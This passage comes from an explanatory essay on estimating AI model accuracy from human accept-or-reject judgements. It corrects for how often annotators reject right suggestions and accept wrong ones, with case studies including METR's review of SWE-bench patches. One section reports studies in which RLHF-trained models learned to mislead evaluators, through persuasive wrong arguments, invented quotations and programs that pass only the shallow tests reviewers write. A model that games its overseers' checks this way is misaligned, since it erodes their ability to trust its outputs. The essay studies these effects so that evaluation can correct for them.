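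Failing such a check is good evidence of carelessness, but an annotator who passes by recognising nonsense may still often accept wrong suggestions that read well. After Eichel and Schulte im Walde had removed unreliable workers, their data still included 871 events that a program had made by randomly replacing words in real ones. At least 70% of the ratings were on the plausible side for 309 of these events, and on the implausible side for only 46. Some random combinations make sense, so the 309 are not all errors, but nobody could have predicted this result from the workers' success on the checks.

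In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) asked online workers to rate pairs of responses by language models. In some pairs, one response was an answer to a different request. Workers rated the misplaced response lower more than 97% of the time, and the researchers concluded that the vast majority were paying attention. In a second, similar experiment, the researchers carefully checked a sample of 300 responses themselves for each type of error. The workers had reported fewer factual errors than the researchers found, and had also missed cases where a response misrepresented the request. A correction based on the 97% would have greatly overestimated the workers' ability to catch such errors.

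As well as attention checks, a study can include calibration items, which are planted to measure error rates. In *Play Favorites*, Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025) had a trained team rate responses by nine language models. The attention checks included responses with the words in reverse order or with up to a third of the characters missing. Annotators who repeatedly failed were removed from the task, and others redid their work. In the final data, accuracy on the checks was over 97%.

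For calibration, a separate and more expert team rated 210 of the ordinary responses. The annotators' accuracy averaged 91% and fell to 84% for helpfulness, even though Spiliopoulou and colleagues counted any rating between the experts' lowest and highest as correct. These figures are more informative than the 97%, but a single accuracy figure is not enough for the correction formula because high accuracy can hide a small discrimination gap, as with the annotator who accepts every answer from a good model. On conciseness, for example, the annotators were 95% accurate, but the correlation between their ratings and the experts' was only 0.12.

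If researchers use the same distractors to exclude annotators and to estimate how often the remaining annotators accept distractors, the estimate will be too low. Suppose that every annotator has a 10% chance of accepting each distractor and judges ten of them, and that the researchers exclude anyone who accepts two or more. They would exclude about 26% of the annotators by chance. The rest would have accepted only 5.3% of their distractors, but they would still accept 10% of new ones, because the exclusion didn't change anyone's judgement.

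The same thing happens with gold items. If every annotator accepts 75% of originals, and the researchers exclude anyone who accepts fewer than seven out of ten, those who remain will appear to accept 81%. With both exclusions and a 60% acceptance rate for the model's suggestions, the corrected accuracy would be 73% instead of 77%. When annotators differ in ability, exclusion can improve the group, but the remaining annotators' scores on the items used to select them will still be higher than their scores on new items.

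Eichel and Schulte im Walde, for example, assumed that events described in Wikipedia were plausible and removed workers who had rejected more than 75% of those they rated. This was reasonable for cleaning the data, but it raised the acceptance rate for Wikipedia events among the remaining workers, so that rate would overestimate *s*. Because the rule removed very strict workers but not very lenient ones, it may also have raised *f*.

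The solution is to use two sets of planted items. Researchers can use one set, made up of easy checks, to exclude annotators by a rule fixed in advance. They can then use the other set to estimate *s* and *f* for the remaining annotators, and should calculate the acceptance rate from those same annotators. Lazar and colleagues excluded nobody, so their originals and distractors do not have this problem.

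## Why annotators reject correct suggestions

Gold items show how often annotators reject correct suggestions but not why, and the remedy depends on the cause. An annotator who doesn't know the material needs more time or training, while one who applies a stricter standard than the study intended needs clearer instructions.

### Limited command of the material

Annotators may fail to recognise a correct restoration if they miss a clue elsewhere in the text. McGovern and colleagues timed specialists as they restored damaged Greek documents with either the model's suggestions or only a database to search. One was a tax receipt from the Egyptian port of Berenike. A man called Germanos signed it, and his name also belongs in the gap for the issuer's name. Three of the four specialists who worked without the model failed to restore the name, while both who had its suggestions succeeded. Across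 the paper's three examples of this kind, specialists failed in seven of eight attempts without the model and in none of six with it.

Seven in eight is not a typical failure rate, because McGovern and colleagues chose these examples to show how the model helps, and the specialists were working under time pressure. Specialists probably reject correct readings less often than they miss them unaided, since the examples suggest that they accept some they would not have found themselves. But the model's first suggestion was correct in all three cases, so we don't know whether the same specialists would have accepted a wrong one.

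More evidence helps annotators only if they can weigh it. Mao (2026), in *When Readability and Source Retention Diverge*, studied how people rate AI translations with the source text on screen. For complex source texts, the ratings did not reflect how much of the source each translation had kept. Raters of such texts may mark down a faithful translation that reads awkwardly and approve a smooth one that leaves things out, which lowers *s* and raises *f*.

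As the English speakers' rejections in the Akkadian study showed, poor command of the material is not the only cause.

### Several valid answers where one is expected

An annotator who has one right answer in mind may reject another. The 2024 study by Palta and colleagues shows how the form of the task can cause such rejections. They took 125 questions from each of two test sets, Social IQa and CommonsenseQA, and collected 5,000 ratings. Each rater saw only one of the possible answers to a question and scored it from 1 ("impossible") to 5 ("very likely"), with 3 meaning "plausible". The top-rated answer differed from the official one in 22.4% of questions.

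The second-best answer had an average rating of 2.88 on Social IQa and 3.23 on CommonsenseQA. Many runners-up were therefore good enough to accept when judged alone. Other annotators saw all the answers together and had to choose one, which meant rejecting every plausible runner-up. Their votes were more divided when the top two answers had similar ratings.

Disputed questions, where the top-rated answer is not the official one, also lower scores. When people chose from the full list, they picked the official answer about 93% of the time on ordinary questions but about 71% on disputed ones. The average score of nine language models fell from 84% to 54% on Social IQa, a steeper drop than people's, and from 83% to 63% on CommonsenseQA, a slightly smaller drop than people's. Some of those lost points must be real mistakes, but an annotator who follows the official key will also reject answers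 that most people would accept.

Comparing a suggestion with a rival creates a similar problem. In the blind comparison described earlier, 20 specialists compared the model's first choice with a modern editor's reading wherever the two differed, giving McGovern and colleagues 874 judgements. The table gives the results for everyday papyri and stone inscriptions. McGovern and colleagues left out literary papyri because only one specialist had judged them.

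| | Everyday papyri | Inscriptions |
|---|---|---|
| Model's reading matches the editor's | 63.0% | 47.8% |
| Where they differ: model's reading better | 16.0% | 19.8% |
| Where they differ: equally good | 20.7% | 16.8% |
| Where they differ: editor's reading better | 55.2% | 56.3% |
| Model at least as good, over all gaps | 77% | 67% |

The calculation that gave 77% for papyri gives 67% for inscriptions, so the paper's headline figure of 77% holds only for everyday papyri. The three verdicts add up to about 92% in each column, and leaving out the missing 8% would raise the papyrus figure by only about one point.

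A specialist may prefer the editor's reading without thinking the model's is wrong. In an account that lists Egyptian villages, the editor restored a place name as "of Aphrodite" and the model suggested "of the city of Aphrodite". Both are plausible ways of naming the same place, but a slight preference for the editor's wording counts against the model. The 77% figure may therefore be too low an estimate of how often the model's readings are acceptable.

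The overall figure may also be too high. The specialists never judged a reading known to be wrong, so some of the "equally good" verdicts may come from people who could not tell a sound reading from an unsound one. Suppose they recognise 90% of the model's readings that really are as good as the editor's, but give the same verdict to 20% of those that are worse. Then only 24% of the differing readings are as good, and the overall figure falls to 72%. If they never overrate a reading but miss a quarter of the good ones, it rises to 81%. Exact matches account for most of the total, so even large errors by the specialists would move it by only a few points. The study included no planted items, so the direction of the error is unknown.

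### Standards stricter than correctness

Programmers who review code often decide whether to use a change, which is a stricter test than whether it works. On most shared software projects, a contributor submits a change as a pull request, and the maintainers (the programmers responsible for the project) either merge it or send it back. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between correct changes and reviewable ones. A correct change can be hard to review if its author doesn't explain it, provides no evidence of testing or won't be available to maintain it.

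In *On the Use of Agentic Coding*, Watanabe, Li and colleagues (2025) found that projects accepted 83.8% of pull requests written by AI agents and 91.0% of those written by people. Most of the rejections had little to do with flaws in the code. For example, another developer had already made the change, or the pull request was too large. These were sensible decisions, but a study that uses acceptance to measure whether code works would count them as errors by the model.

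The difference between 83.8% and 91.0% may not hold elsewhere. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) notes that studies using largely the same collection of pull requests find differences in acceptance in opposite directions, depending on which agents and projects they include.

### How METR corrected for strict reviewers

In March 2026, METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, published a study of how often reviewers reject good code. It concerned SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from open-source software projects. A program scores each solution, or patch, by running tests. METR wanted to know how many of the patches that pass would also satisfy the people who run the projects.

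Four active maintainers, two from scikit-learn, one from Sphinx and one from pytest, reviewed 296 pull requests by AI models, covering 95 of the problems. The five models dated from mid-2024 to September 2025. METR mixed in 47 human-written patches that the projects had merged, to serve as gold items. The maintainers knew that some patches were human-written, but not which ones. They either accepted each patch or requested changes and gave a reason.

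Maintainers accepted 68% of the patches that had already been merged, so METR divided every model's acceptance rate by 0.68, which turns a raw 34% into 50%. Both the raw and adjusted rates count a patch that failed the tests as rejected. On average, the models' acceptance rates were 34.9 percentage points below their test pass rates before the adjustment and 24.2 points below after it. These gaps imply that about 58% of patches passed the tests and that maintainers accepted about 23%, or 33% after the adjustment. METR concludes that maintainers would reject roughly half of the patches that pass the tests.

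The maintainers rejected almost a third of the merged patches, but they usually thought the patches were nearly good enough. On average they rated the merged patches as about 90% of the way to an acceptable solution, and they rated about 85% of them at 80% or higher. METR sees this as a sign of subjective judgement about the last details. The maintainers were also reviewing old problems without the automatic checks they normally use.

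Some of the rejections may come from differences between maintainers, but the study can't show how many because only one maintainer reviewed each patch. The average difference between test scores and maintainers' scores was 18 points for scikit-learn, 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest. A single person judged all the pytest patches, so that large difference could come from a strict reviewer or from a project where the agents do badly. A separate correction for each project would not show which, since it would rest on only a fraction of the 47 merged patches. METR did rule out one other source of variation, finding that maintainers who had already reviewed several solutions to a problem were no stricter or more lenient with the next one.

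The maintainers' reasons for rejecting AI patches ranged from failing to fix the problem to poor style. A rejection for style alone is a reviewer error if the standard is code that works, but not if it is code that a project would merge. Dividing by 0.68 corrects only for the strictness that maintainers also applied to human patches, and AI patches may have more faults of style. METR found GPT-5 substantially weaker on code quality than Anthropic's models, for instance. The divided score therefore estimates the share of patches that are fit to merge, which may be well below the share that work.

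### What dividing by 0.68 assumes

METR's division is the Rogan–Gladen formula with *f* set to zero:

θ = (*a* − 0)/(*s* − 0) = *a*/*s*

Dividing the raw score of 34% by *s* = 0.68, the share of good patches accepted, gives an accuracy of 50%, but this assumes that maintainers never accept a bad patch. If the whole procedure accepts 10% of bad patches (*f* = 0.10), the estimate falls to (0.34 − 0.10)/(0.68 − 0.10) = 0.24/0.58, or about 41%. Any *f* above zero lowers the estimate as long as the raw score is below 68%, so 50% is the highest accuracy consistent with a raw score of 34% and *s* = 0.68.

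The true figure may be closer to 50% than to 41%, because the tests had already removed many of the bad patches before the maintainers saw them. Suppose that 60% of a model's patches pass the tests, that every good patch is among them, and that maintainers accept 10% of the bad ones that remain. Then

θ = (0.34 − 0.10 × 0.60)/(0.68 − 0.10) ≈ 48%

The estimate would fall to 41% only if maintainers accepted about 31% of the bad patches that pass the tests. They might, because the tests missed the faults in these patches and METR told the maintainers that the patches had passed an automated check. METR did not plant any such patches in the study, so nobody knows the actual rate.

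METR checked the assumption that good patches pass the tests. Maintainers reviewed 31 patches that failed the tests, covering 27 problems, and found a valid patch for only one problem (3.7%). The patches came from a pilot and a later check and were not a random sample. Even if they had been, one case in 27 would be compatible with a true rate as high as 19%. Adjusting for the 3.7% rate hardly changed METR's results.

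The check also provides a little evidence about *f*, because maintainers rejected nearly all the patches that had failed the tests. But it covers only faults that tests can catch, and the bad patches that could inflate METR's scores are those that pass the tests.

### What 47 patches can show

The acceptance rate of 68% (32 of 47 patches) has a 95% confidence interval of about 54% to 80%. The table shows the corrected accuracy for a raw score of 34% at each end of that interval. Here, *f* refers to the whole procedure, including the tests.

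| Share of good patches accepted (*s*) | Corrected accuracy if *f* = 0 | Corrected accuracy if *f* = 0.10 |
|---|---|---|
| 54% | 63% | 55% |
| 68% | 50% | 41% |
| 80% | 43% | 34% |

With *f* = 0, the corrected accuracy could be from 43% to 63%, before allowing for the uncertainty in the 34%. METR acknowledges that its error bars leave out the uncertainty in the 68%. The real interval is probably even wider, because the 47 decisions came from only four people, whose habits may not be typical.

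METR's main conclusion would still hold at either end of the interval. The average difference between test scores and maintainers' scores would be about 15 or 29 points instead of 24, so test scores would still overstate how much code is fit to merge. The models' ranking would not change either, because METR divides all their scores by the same number.

METR notes that it studied only part of one benchmark and ran the agents in only one way. The agents also had a single attempt, whereas human developers usually revise their work after a review. METR therefore doesn't claim that the models couldn't write acceptable code, and it expects that better instructions would have fixed many of the faults.

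It also warns that hiding the source may not have worked. The merged patches were public, so maintainers might have recognised some and accepted them for that reason. They would then accept less than 68% of good patches they had not seen before, and dividing by 0.68 would correct too little. Maintainers might also have recognised AI-written code by its style and held it to a higher standard, which would again make the correction too small.

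### Does knowing that a machine wrote it lower acceptance?

Programmers say they treat AI-written code more strictly than human-written code. Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Plausible Is Not Enough*, asked 239 practitioners the same questions about pull requests written by people and by AI. Of the practitioners, 64.9% said they had less initial trust in the AI pull requests. If doubts remained at the end of a review, 19.4% said they would block a human's pull request and 43.9% said they would block an AI's. These figures are self-reported, and some of the extra caution may reflect real differences in quality.

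Experiments can separate the effect of a label from the effect of quality by changing only what people are told. In mid-2024, Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt showed 3,861 British adults a news-style article about universal basic income (*AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, 2025). Half of them also saw a note saying ChatGPT had generated it. The note lowered the article's perceived accuracy by a small but clear 0.163 points on a five-point scale.

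Labels have larger effects on matters of taste. Haverals and Martin (2025), in *The human-authorship halo*, had 556 people decide which of two passages better matched a given literary style. One was by the French writer Raymond Queneau, in English translation, and the other by GPT-4. People chose the AI passage 55.3% of the time without labels, 47.8% with correct labels, and 61.5% with the labels swapped. Zhu, Weissburg and colleagues (2024), in *Human Bias in the Face of AI*, found that raters who couldn't tell human from AI text still favoured whichever text was labelled "Human Generated", by more than 30%.

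The experiment closest to a plausibility judgement is by Singh, Sovrano and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of complexity and provenance on code review decisions*. They asked 385 participants to accept or reject a proposed code revision, rather than choose the better of two passages. Some revisions were correct and others were not, and the researchers labelled each as the work of a person or an AI. The label had no statistically supported effect on the decisions.

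*Where AI Use Is Normalized* (Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues, 2026) reported a similar result with 447 Microsoft engineers, who each rated the same four pieces of code. A note saying that the author had used AI made no detectable difference to ratings of the code or its author. A label describing the author as junior lowered both, so labels could affect these reviewers' ratings. However, the engineers rated the code rather than accepting or rejecting it, and some may not have noticed the AI note.

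Familiarity with AI may explain why the label mattered so little. Almost all the Microsoft engineers (97.8%) used AI to write code. Butler and colleagues cite an earlier study at a large Chinese technology company, where reviewers rated engineers as less competent if they had used AI. That penalty came almost entirely from reviewers who had not adopted AI tools themselves. On this evidence, an AI label probably has little effect on programmers who use AI every day. It could still affect historians or members of the public who rarely use AI, and nobody has tested whether it makes specialists in ancient texts reject correct readings.

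A label can also change how people judge wrong answers. *Label Over Logic?* (2026) reports an experiment in which people rated how logical comments were. Comments with faulty reasoning scored 2.35 without a label and about the same (2.48) when labelled as AI-written, but 3.35 when labelled as human-written. In an accept-or-reject study, this effect would raise *f* for suggestions that annotators believe a person wrote.

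Studies with planted items may be especially prone to these effects, because they mix human and machine text. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) cites research in which people trusted AI-written text less only when they believed they were seeing a mix of AI and human texts. Hiding which texts came from AI doesn't always prevent this. In *Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?* (2025), 19 annotators distinguished human from machine text with 87.6% accuracy across nine languages, although suggestions of a few words are probably harder to tell apart.

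If annotators recognise the model's suggestions and judge them more harshly than the originals, the correction will underestimate the model's accuracy. Suppose they accept 75% of originals but only 65% of the model's right suggestions, and 10% of wrong suggestions from any source. A model that is right 60% of the time will then have 43% of its suggestions accepted, and the formula gives an accuracy of (0.43 − 0.10)/(0.75 − 0.10), or about 51%. As with generosity, the correction accounts for suspicion only if it affects every item equally.

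## Why annotators accept wrong suggestions

Checking a suggestion takes effort and often requires knowledge the annotator doesn't have. Annotators therefore also rely on cues such as a confident tone or stated reasons, which wrong suggestions can have too.

Some features raise acceptance of right and wrong suggestions alike. Both *s* and *f* then rise, and researchers can still correct the acceptance rate if the planted items share the feature. A feature does more harm when it mainly raises acceptance of wrong suggestions, because this shrinks the discrimination gap.

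### Confident wording

Hosking and colleagues tested the effect of tone in their second experiment. They gave five language models hidden instructions about style, for example to answer authoritatively or cautiously. Online workers marked the errors in 1,500 responses, including the 300 that the researchers also checked.

The table shows how many responses each group judged to contain a factual error. The last column gives the minimum share of errors the workers missed, assuming every error they reported was real.

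| Hidden instruction | Errors reported by workers | Errors found by researchers | Share missed, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% | 79% |
| Be cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% | 43% |
| Be authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% | 91% |
| Use simple words | 5.1% | 25.0% | 80% |
| Use complex language | 4.4% | 18.6% | 76% |

If accepting a response means marking it free of factual errors, *f* was at least 0.91 for authoritative responses and perhaps as low as 0.43 for cautious ones. These figures are rough because the researchers checked only about 60 responses in each row. The instructions also changed more than the tone, since cautious responses tended to be shorter and make fewer claims. They therefore contained fewer errors, so this difference cannot explain why workers reported more errors in them.

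The workers had instructions to check facts on Wikipedia or Google, which takes much longer than noticing a response's tone. Hosking and colleagues suspect that people form a first impression of a response and let it influence their judgement of each type of error. Their first experiment supports this. It included responses written for a different request, which were irrelevant but no less factual, yet workers also reported more factual errors in them.

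In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) isolated the effect of wording by hiding the answer. They asked bilingual participants hard geography questions, such as what the capital of Kiribati is, and showed them only the opening words of a model's reply. Participants then chose whether to rely on the reply or look up the answer. When the opening was confident, they relied on the reply 66% of the time in English, 55% in French, 62% in German and 79% in Japanese. Because participants never saw an answer, these rates are the same for right and wrong answers, and the discrimination gap is zero.

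Rathi and colleagues also had models answer multiple-choice questions and express their confidence in words. About 11% of GPT-4o's confident answers were wrong in English and 15% in Japanese. Multiplying these error rates by the reliance rates suggests that people would rely on a wrong answer in about 7% of GPT-4o's confident English replies and 12% of its Japanese ones. For Llama-3.1-8B, a much smaller model, the figures are 25% and 55%. This calculation treats people as relying on wrong answers as often as right ones, so it overstates the risk for annotators who can recognise some mistakes.

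The same participants also relied on hedged replies more in Japanese than in English, so a hedge like "I think" is a weaker warning in Japanese. A study with annotators working in several languages should estimate *f* separately for each language.

### Complex language and length

In Hosking and colleagues' experiment, workers did not miss a larger share of factual errors when responses used complex language. They missed at least 76% of the errors in complex responses and at least 80% in simple ones, a difference well within the uncertainty. Complex language may have hidden repetition, however. The researchers found repetition in 15.2% of complex responses, while the workers found it in only 3.2%. When the models had no instruction about style, the figures were 5.1% for the researchers and 3.2% for the workers.

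Workers also rated longer responses higher for overall quality, up to the point where repetition became a problem. The longer responses may have been better, so this doesn't show that length misleads anyone.

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) directly tested how the length of an explanation affects people's confidence in a model's answer. Participants saw a question with a model's answer and estimated the probability that the answer was right. Some answers came with a long explanation (typically 64 to 115 words, depending on the model), some with a short one (24 to 34 words), and some with only a statement of how sure the model was.

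Longer explanations made participants more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Given one right and one wrong answer, they had a 54% chance of being more confident in the right one when explanations were long and a 57% chance when there were none, compared with 50% for guessing. In an accept-or-reject study, extra length would therefore probably raise *s* and *f* by similar amounts. If both rose by 10 points from the earlier 0.75 and 0.10, the acceptance rate for a model that is right 60% of the time would rise from 49% to 59% with no change in accuracy.

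Wording helps people judge an answer if it reflects how likely the answer is to be right. Steyvers and colleagues calculated each model's confidence from the probabilities it assigned to possible answers. In cases where the wording matched that confidence, such as "I am not sure" for a low value, participants distinguished right answers from wrong ones better than they had with the models' usual explanations.

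### Arguments for and against an answer

*Arguments that Alter Minds* (Palta, Rankel and colleagues, 2026) measured how arguments change plausibility ratings. The study used 100 everyday questions from the 2024 study described earlier, each with the official answer and one wrong option. GPT-4o wrote one argument for and one against each option. For example, one question asks where a person without a car could listen to talk radio in private. The official answer is "bedroom", and the argument against it was that many people share their bedroom.

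New raters gave 3,000 ratings, scoring the options from 1 to 5 after reading the argument for, the argument against, or both. The table shows how their average ratings differed from the earlier ones, which people gave without seeing any argument.

| Argument shown | Right answers, Social IQa | Wrong answers, Social IQa | Right answers, CommonsenseQA | Wrong answers, CommonsenseQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
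| For | −0.26 | +0.47 | −0.44 | +0.45 |
| Against | −1.39 | −0.49 | −1.08 | −0.45 |
| Both | −0.75 | +0.05 | −0.65 | −0.17 |

Arguments for an answer made it seem more plausible if it was wrong but less plausible if it was right. Palta and colleagues suggest an explanation based on the philosopher Paul Grice's principle that speakers say as much as they need to and no more. If someone argues that an obvious answer is plausible, a reader may conclude that it is merely plausible. The study did not test this explanation.

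Every kind of argument brought the ratings of right and wrong answers closer together. On Social IQa, the difference between them was about 1.8 points without arguments, 1.0 with an argument for the answer, 0.9 with one against it and 1.0 with both. Ratings of right answers started near the top of the scale and had more room to fall, which may explain some of this, but not why ratings of wrong answers rose with a favourable argument and fell with an unfavourable one.

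These were ratings, so they do not give *s* or *f* directly, but they suggest that a model that adds an argument for each suggestion could both lower *s* and raise *f*. Lack of expertise does not explain this, since the questions required only common sense.

Arguments can also change people's decisions about facts. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) asked 80 online workers to decide whether claims were true. One group saw an explanation from ChatGPT that included its verdict. When that verdict was wrong, they agreed with it 65% of the time, compared with 51% for workers who saw only the claim. Seeing a verdict may account for some of the difference, but workers often mentioned that the explanation looked convincing, especially if it quoted sources.

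### Mistakes that reviewers do not check for

A reviewer who checks only for certain kinds of mistakes will accept a suggestion that contains only other kinds. Training can make the overlooked kinds more common. Many developers use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which they collect people's judgements of a model's outputs and train a second model, the reward model, to predict those judgements. They then adjust the first model so that its outputs score higher. If people overlook a kind of mistake, the reward model probably won't give lower scores for it, so the training won't discourage it.

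Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured *f* before and after such training. They used two small models, now several generations old, and 250 problems for each of two tasks:

- **Question answering.** The model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. The 35 evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes to decide which answer was right.
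- **Programming.** The model wrote a program to solve a difficult problem. The 10 evaluators, students of computer science or electronic engineering, had ten minutes to decide whether it worked, and could run it on tests of their own.

For question answering, Wen and colleagues tried two reward models: a task-specific one trained on people's judgements of arguments about such passages, and a general one trained on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare chatbots' replies. For programming, they had too few human judgements to train a reward model. They instead rewarded programs that passed the two easiest tests, because a pilot study had shown that evaluators mostly wrote a few simple tests.

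| Task and reward | Change in acceptance rate | Evaluators' errors, before and after | *f* before | *f* after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering, task-specific | +6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Question answering, general | +9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Acceptance rose while accuracy barely changed. Wen and colleagues calculated *f* only from questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the increase does not come from a different set of questions. Each rate is based on roughly 100 questions, so a 24-point increase is uncertain by about 14 points either way.

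With the task-specific reward, the evaluators ended up with an error rate of 58.5%, which is worse than chance. If half of the model's answers were right, the discrimination gap was about −0.17, so evaluators accepted wrong answers more often than right ones. On the same assumption, the gap with the general reward would have fallen from about 0.18 to 0.04, which is too small for the correction formula to be useful.

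The evaluators' comments show how they came to accept wrong answers. Before training, the model's arguments for wrong answers often contradicted themselves or quoted irrelevant text. After training, the arguments were more consistent, and their invented quotations and statistics looked more relevant. In programming, wrong programs from the original model typically failed the first test an evaluator tried. After training, some wrong programs passed all of the three to five tests an evaluator tried. One of these passed only 26.8% of the full set of tests for its problem. The original model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% but failed the evaluator's first test. The trained model's wrong programs were also harder to read and had fewer of the obvious faults that evaluators look for first.

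Carelessness does not explain the increase. Evaluators used the full three minutes on question answering both before and after the model's training. They spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests for them. When Wen and colleagues rewarded the models for correct answers instead of approval, accuracy improved and *f* rose much less.

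### Was the training realistic?

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, dispute that ordinary RLHF would have this effect. They examined the study's code and found that it had cut the passages so short during training that 86 to 88% of the questions were unanswerable. The reward models received none of the passages. Training could therefore make the arguments more persuasive but hardly make the answers more accurate.

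They then repeated the training with the general reward, but used a newer model that could fit the full passages and gave those passages to both programs. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas it had stayed at around 50% in the original study. When they kept the newer model but again shortened its passages and hid them from the reward model, accuracy stayed close to chance, though it did not fall as the reward rose. The original result therefore seems to depend on the details of the setup.

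Wen and colleagues told Chandna and colleagues that the limited information was deliberate, since people who judge a model's answers often can't read a long source either. This reasonably describes hurried annotation, but it doesn't justify calling the training "standard". Chandna and colleagues also point out that the original paper never mentioned these limits.

The criticism is weaker for programming. The code had cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited program length, which may have encouraged dense programs that are hard to review. Chandna and colleagues did not retrain the programming model and did not repeat the human part of the study for either task.

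Their findings make it doubtful that RLHF usually raises *f* by 18 to 24 points, but the evaluators still accepted many more wrong answers from one version of a model than from another.

*Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports that after RLHF, more than 80% of a model's responses received the top rating from evaluators, a 48% increase. On a benchmark called Marketplace, empty rhetoric, vague wording, unverified claims and true but misleading statements all became more common. These results support the idea that training for approval can encourage misleading language. They do not show how often evaluators accepted wrong answers, so they cannot confirm how much *f* increased.

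### Why *f* depends on the model as well as the annotator

Because *f* is an average over a model's wrong suggestions, it can change when the model does, even if the annotators judge exactly as before.

Suppose that annotators accept 5% of obvious mistakes and 60% of subtle ones, and that a model makes 32 obvious mistakes and 8 subtle ones in 100 suggestions. The annotators accept about 6.4 of these 40 wrong suggestions, so *f*, the share of wrong suggestions they accept, is 0.16. The developers then fix 24 of the obvious mistakes. Annotators now accept about 5.2 of the remaining 16, and *f* is 0.33. The model has improved and annotators accept fewer wrong suggestions in total, but *f* has roughly doubled.

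In this example *f* rises because the easy mistakes have gone. In Wen and colleagues' study it rose because wrong answers to the same questions became more convincing. Either change makes an earlier estimate of *f* misleading. Suppose that a model is right half the time both before and after training, and that *s* stays at 0.75. If *f* rises from 0.41 to 0.65, as it did with the task-specific reward, the acceptance rate goes from 58% to 70%. A team that still used the old *f* would calculate

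(0.70 − 0.41)/(0.75 − 0.41) ≈ 85%

and would report an improvement of 35 points when there had been none. Researchers therefore need to estimate *f* again for each version of a model, using distractors about as convincing as that version's own mistakes.

Annotators also differ from one another. In Wen and colleagues' study, 71% of evaluators made more errors after the model was trained with the task-specific reward. A value of *f* from one group of annotators may therefore not hold for another group judging the same model.

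### What can lower *f*

Si and colleagues' experiment gives the clearest figures on the value of sources. They compared five groups of 16 workers, each of whom checked 20 claims. Some groups saw Wikipedia passages, either instead of ChatGPT's explanation or alongside it. Another group saw one ChatGPT argument that the claim was true and one that it was false. The table counts agreement with ChatGPT's original verdict as acceptance, even in groups that didn't see that verdict.

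| What workers saw | *s* | *f* | Discrimination gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 0.61 | 0.51 | 0.10 |
| Explanation with verdict | 0.87 | 0.65 | 0.22 |
| Wikipedia passages | 0.79 | 0.46 | 0.33 |
| Arguments on both sides | 0.73 | 0.44 | 0.29 |
| Passages and explanation | 0.87 | 0.57 | 0.30 |

Workers' overall accuracy was almost the same with the explanation (74%) as with the passages (73%), but *f* was lower and the gap was larger with the passages. Adding the explanation to the passages raised *f* again. Showing arguments on both sides lowered *f* about as much as the passages did, but also lowered *s*. Each group had so few workers that small differences in the table are weak evidence. Even with the passages, workers reached the wrong verdict on nearly half of the claims that ChatGPT had got wrong, though these may have been harder.

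Reading the passages took 2.5 minutes per claim, compared with 1.0 for the explanation. But extra time is not enough by itself. Across all five groups, workers' time had almost no correlation with their accuracy (0.10). Time probably helps only if annotators can use it for something useful, such as reading a source or running a thorough set of tests. Wen and colleagues did not vary their time limits, so their results don't establish how much *f* would have fallen with longer ones. Three minutes was certainly too short to read a passage of around 5,000 tokens. The study's answer key came from groups of three to five people who had no time limit.

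When a task is demanding, people may stop checking answers. In *Plausibility as Failure*, Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues (2025) had people evaluate several chatbots over three rounds of increasingly dense tasks. As the tasks became denser, evaluators relied more on surface cues and accepted wrong answers that were well written. The study is mainly descriptive and does not report an error rate for each round.

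Knowledge of the subject should lower *f*, but none of these studies compares experts with novices under the same conditions. Non-experts added little in Steyvers and colleagues' study. After seeing a model's answer to a specialist multiple-choice question, they gave the same answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the model had been right on 39% of those questions. Expertise doesn't remove the problem, since Wen and colleagues' evaluators were experienced programmers and still accepted 30% of wrong programs before the model's training and 48% after.

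A reference answer makes the task easier, because the judge only has to decide whether two answers mean the same thing. Steyvers and colleagues used GPT-4o to compare another model's short answers with reference answers, and it agreed with human scoring on 97% of 336 questions. The model that answered the questions got 37% of them wrong, or about 124. Even if every disagreement was a wrong answer that GPT-4o accepted, GPT-4o's *f* would be below 0.10 relative to the human scores. This figure is only a rough guide to what people could achieve, because the judge was a language model and the questions were trivia.

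## How seeing the model's suggestion first changes the judgement

Researchers can estimate a model's accuracy by showing annotators its answer and asking whether it is right, as accept-or-reject studies do, or by having annotators answer the question unaided and comparing the two answers. These methods can give very different accuracy figures for the same model, partly because of anchoring, the tendency of a first answer to pull later judgements towards it. An annotator who would have answered "B" unaided may accept "A" after seeing the model suggest it.

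### What a displayed answer does to *s* and *f*

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *AI Knows Best?*, asked 47 trained tutors and 48 online workers whether a tutor's praise of a student was effective. Participants judged 20 cases without help and others with GPT-4's verdict on the screen. GPT-4 was wrong about four cases in every 20.

The table counts any answer that matches GPT-4's as acceptance, even when participants had not seen GPT-4's verdict. The values of *f* come from the study, and those of *s* follow from *f* and the participants' overall accuracy.

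| | *s* | *f* | Discrimination gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tutors, verdict hidden | 0.75 | 0.52 | 0.23 |
| Tutors, verdict shown | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.13 |
| Online workers, verdict hidden | 0.78 | 0.54 | 0.24 |
| Online workers, verdict shown | 0.87 | 0.76 | 0.11 |

Seeing GPT-4's verdict barely changed the tutors' overall accuracy. It raised the online workers' accuracy from 71% to 74%, because they followed GPT-4 more often and it was usually right. But both groups also followed more of its mistakes, and the discrimination gap roughly halved.

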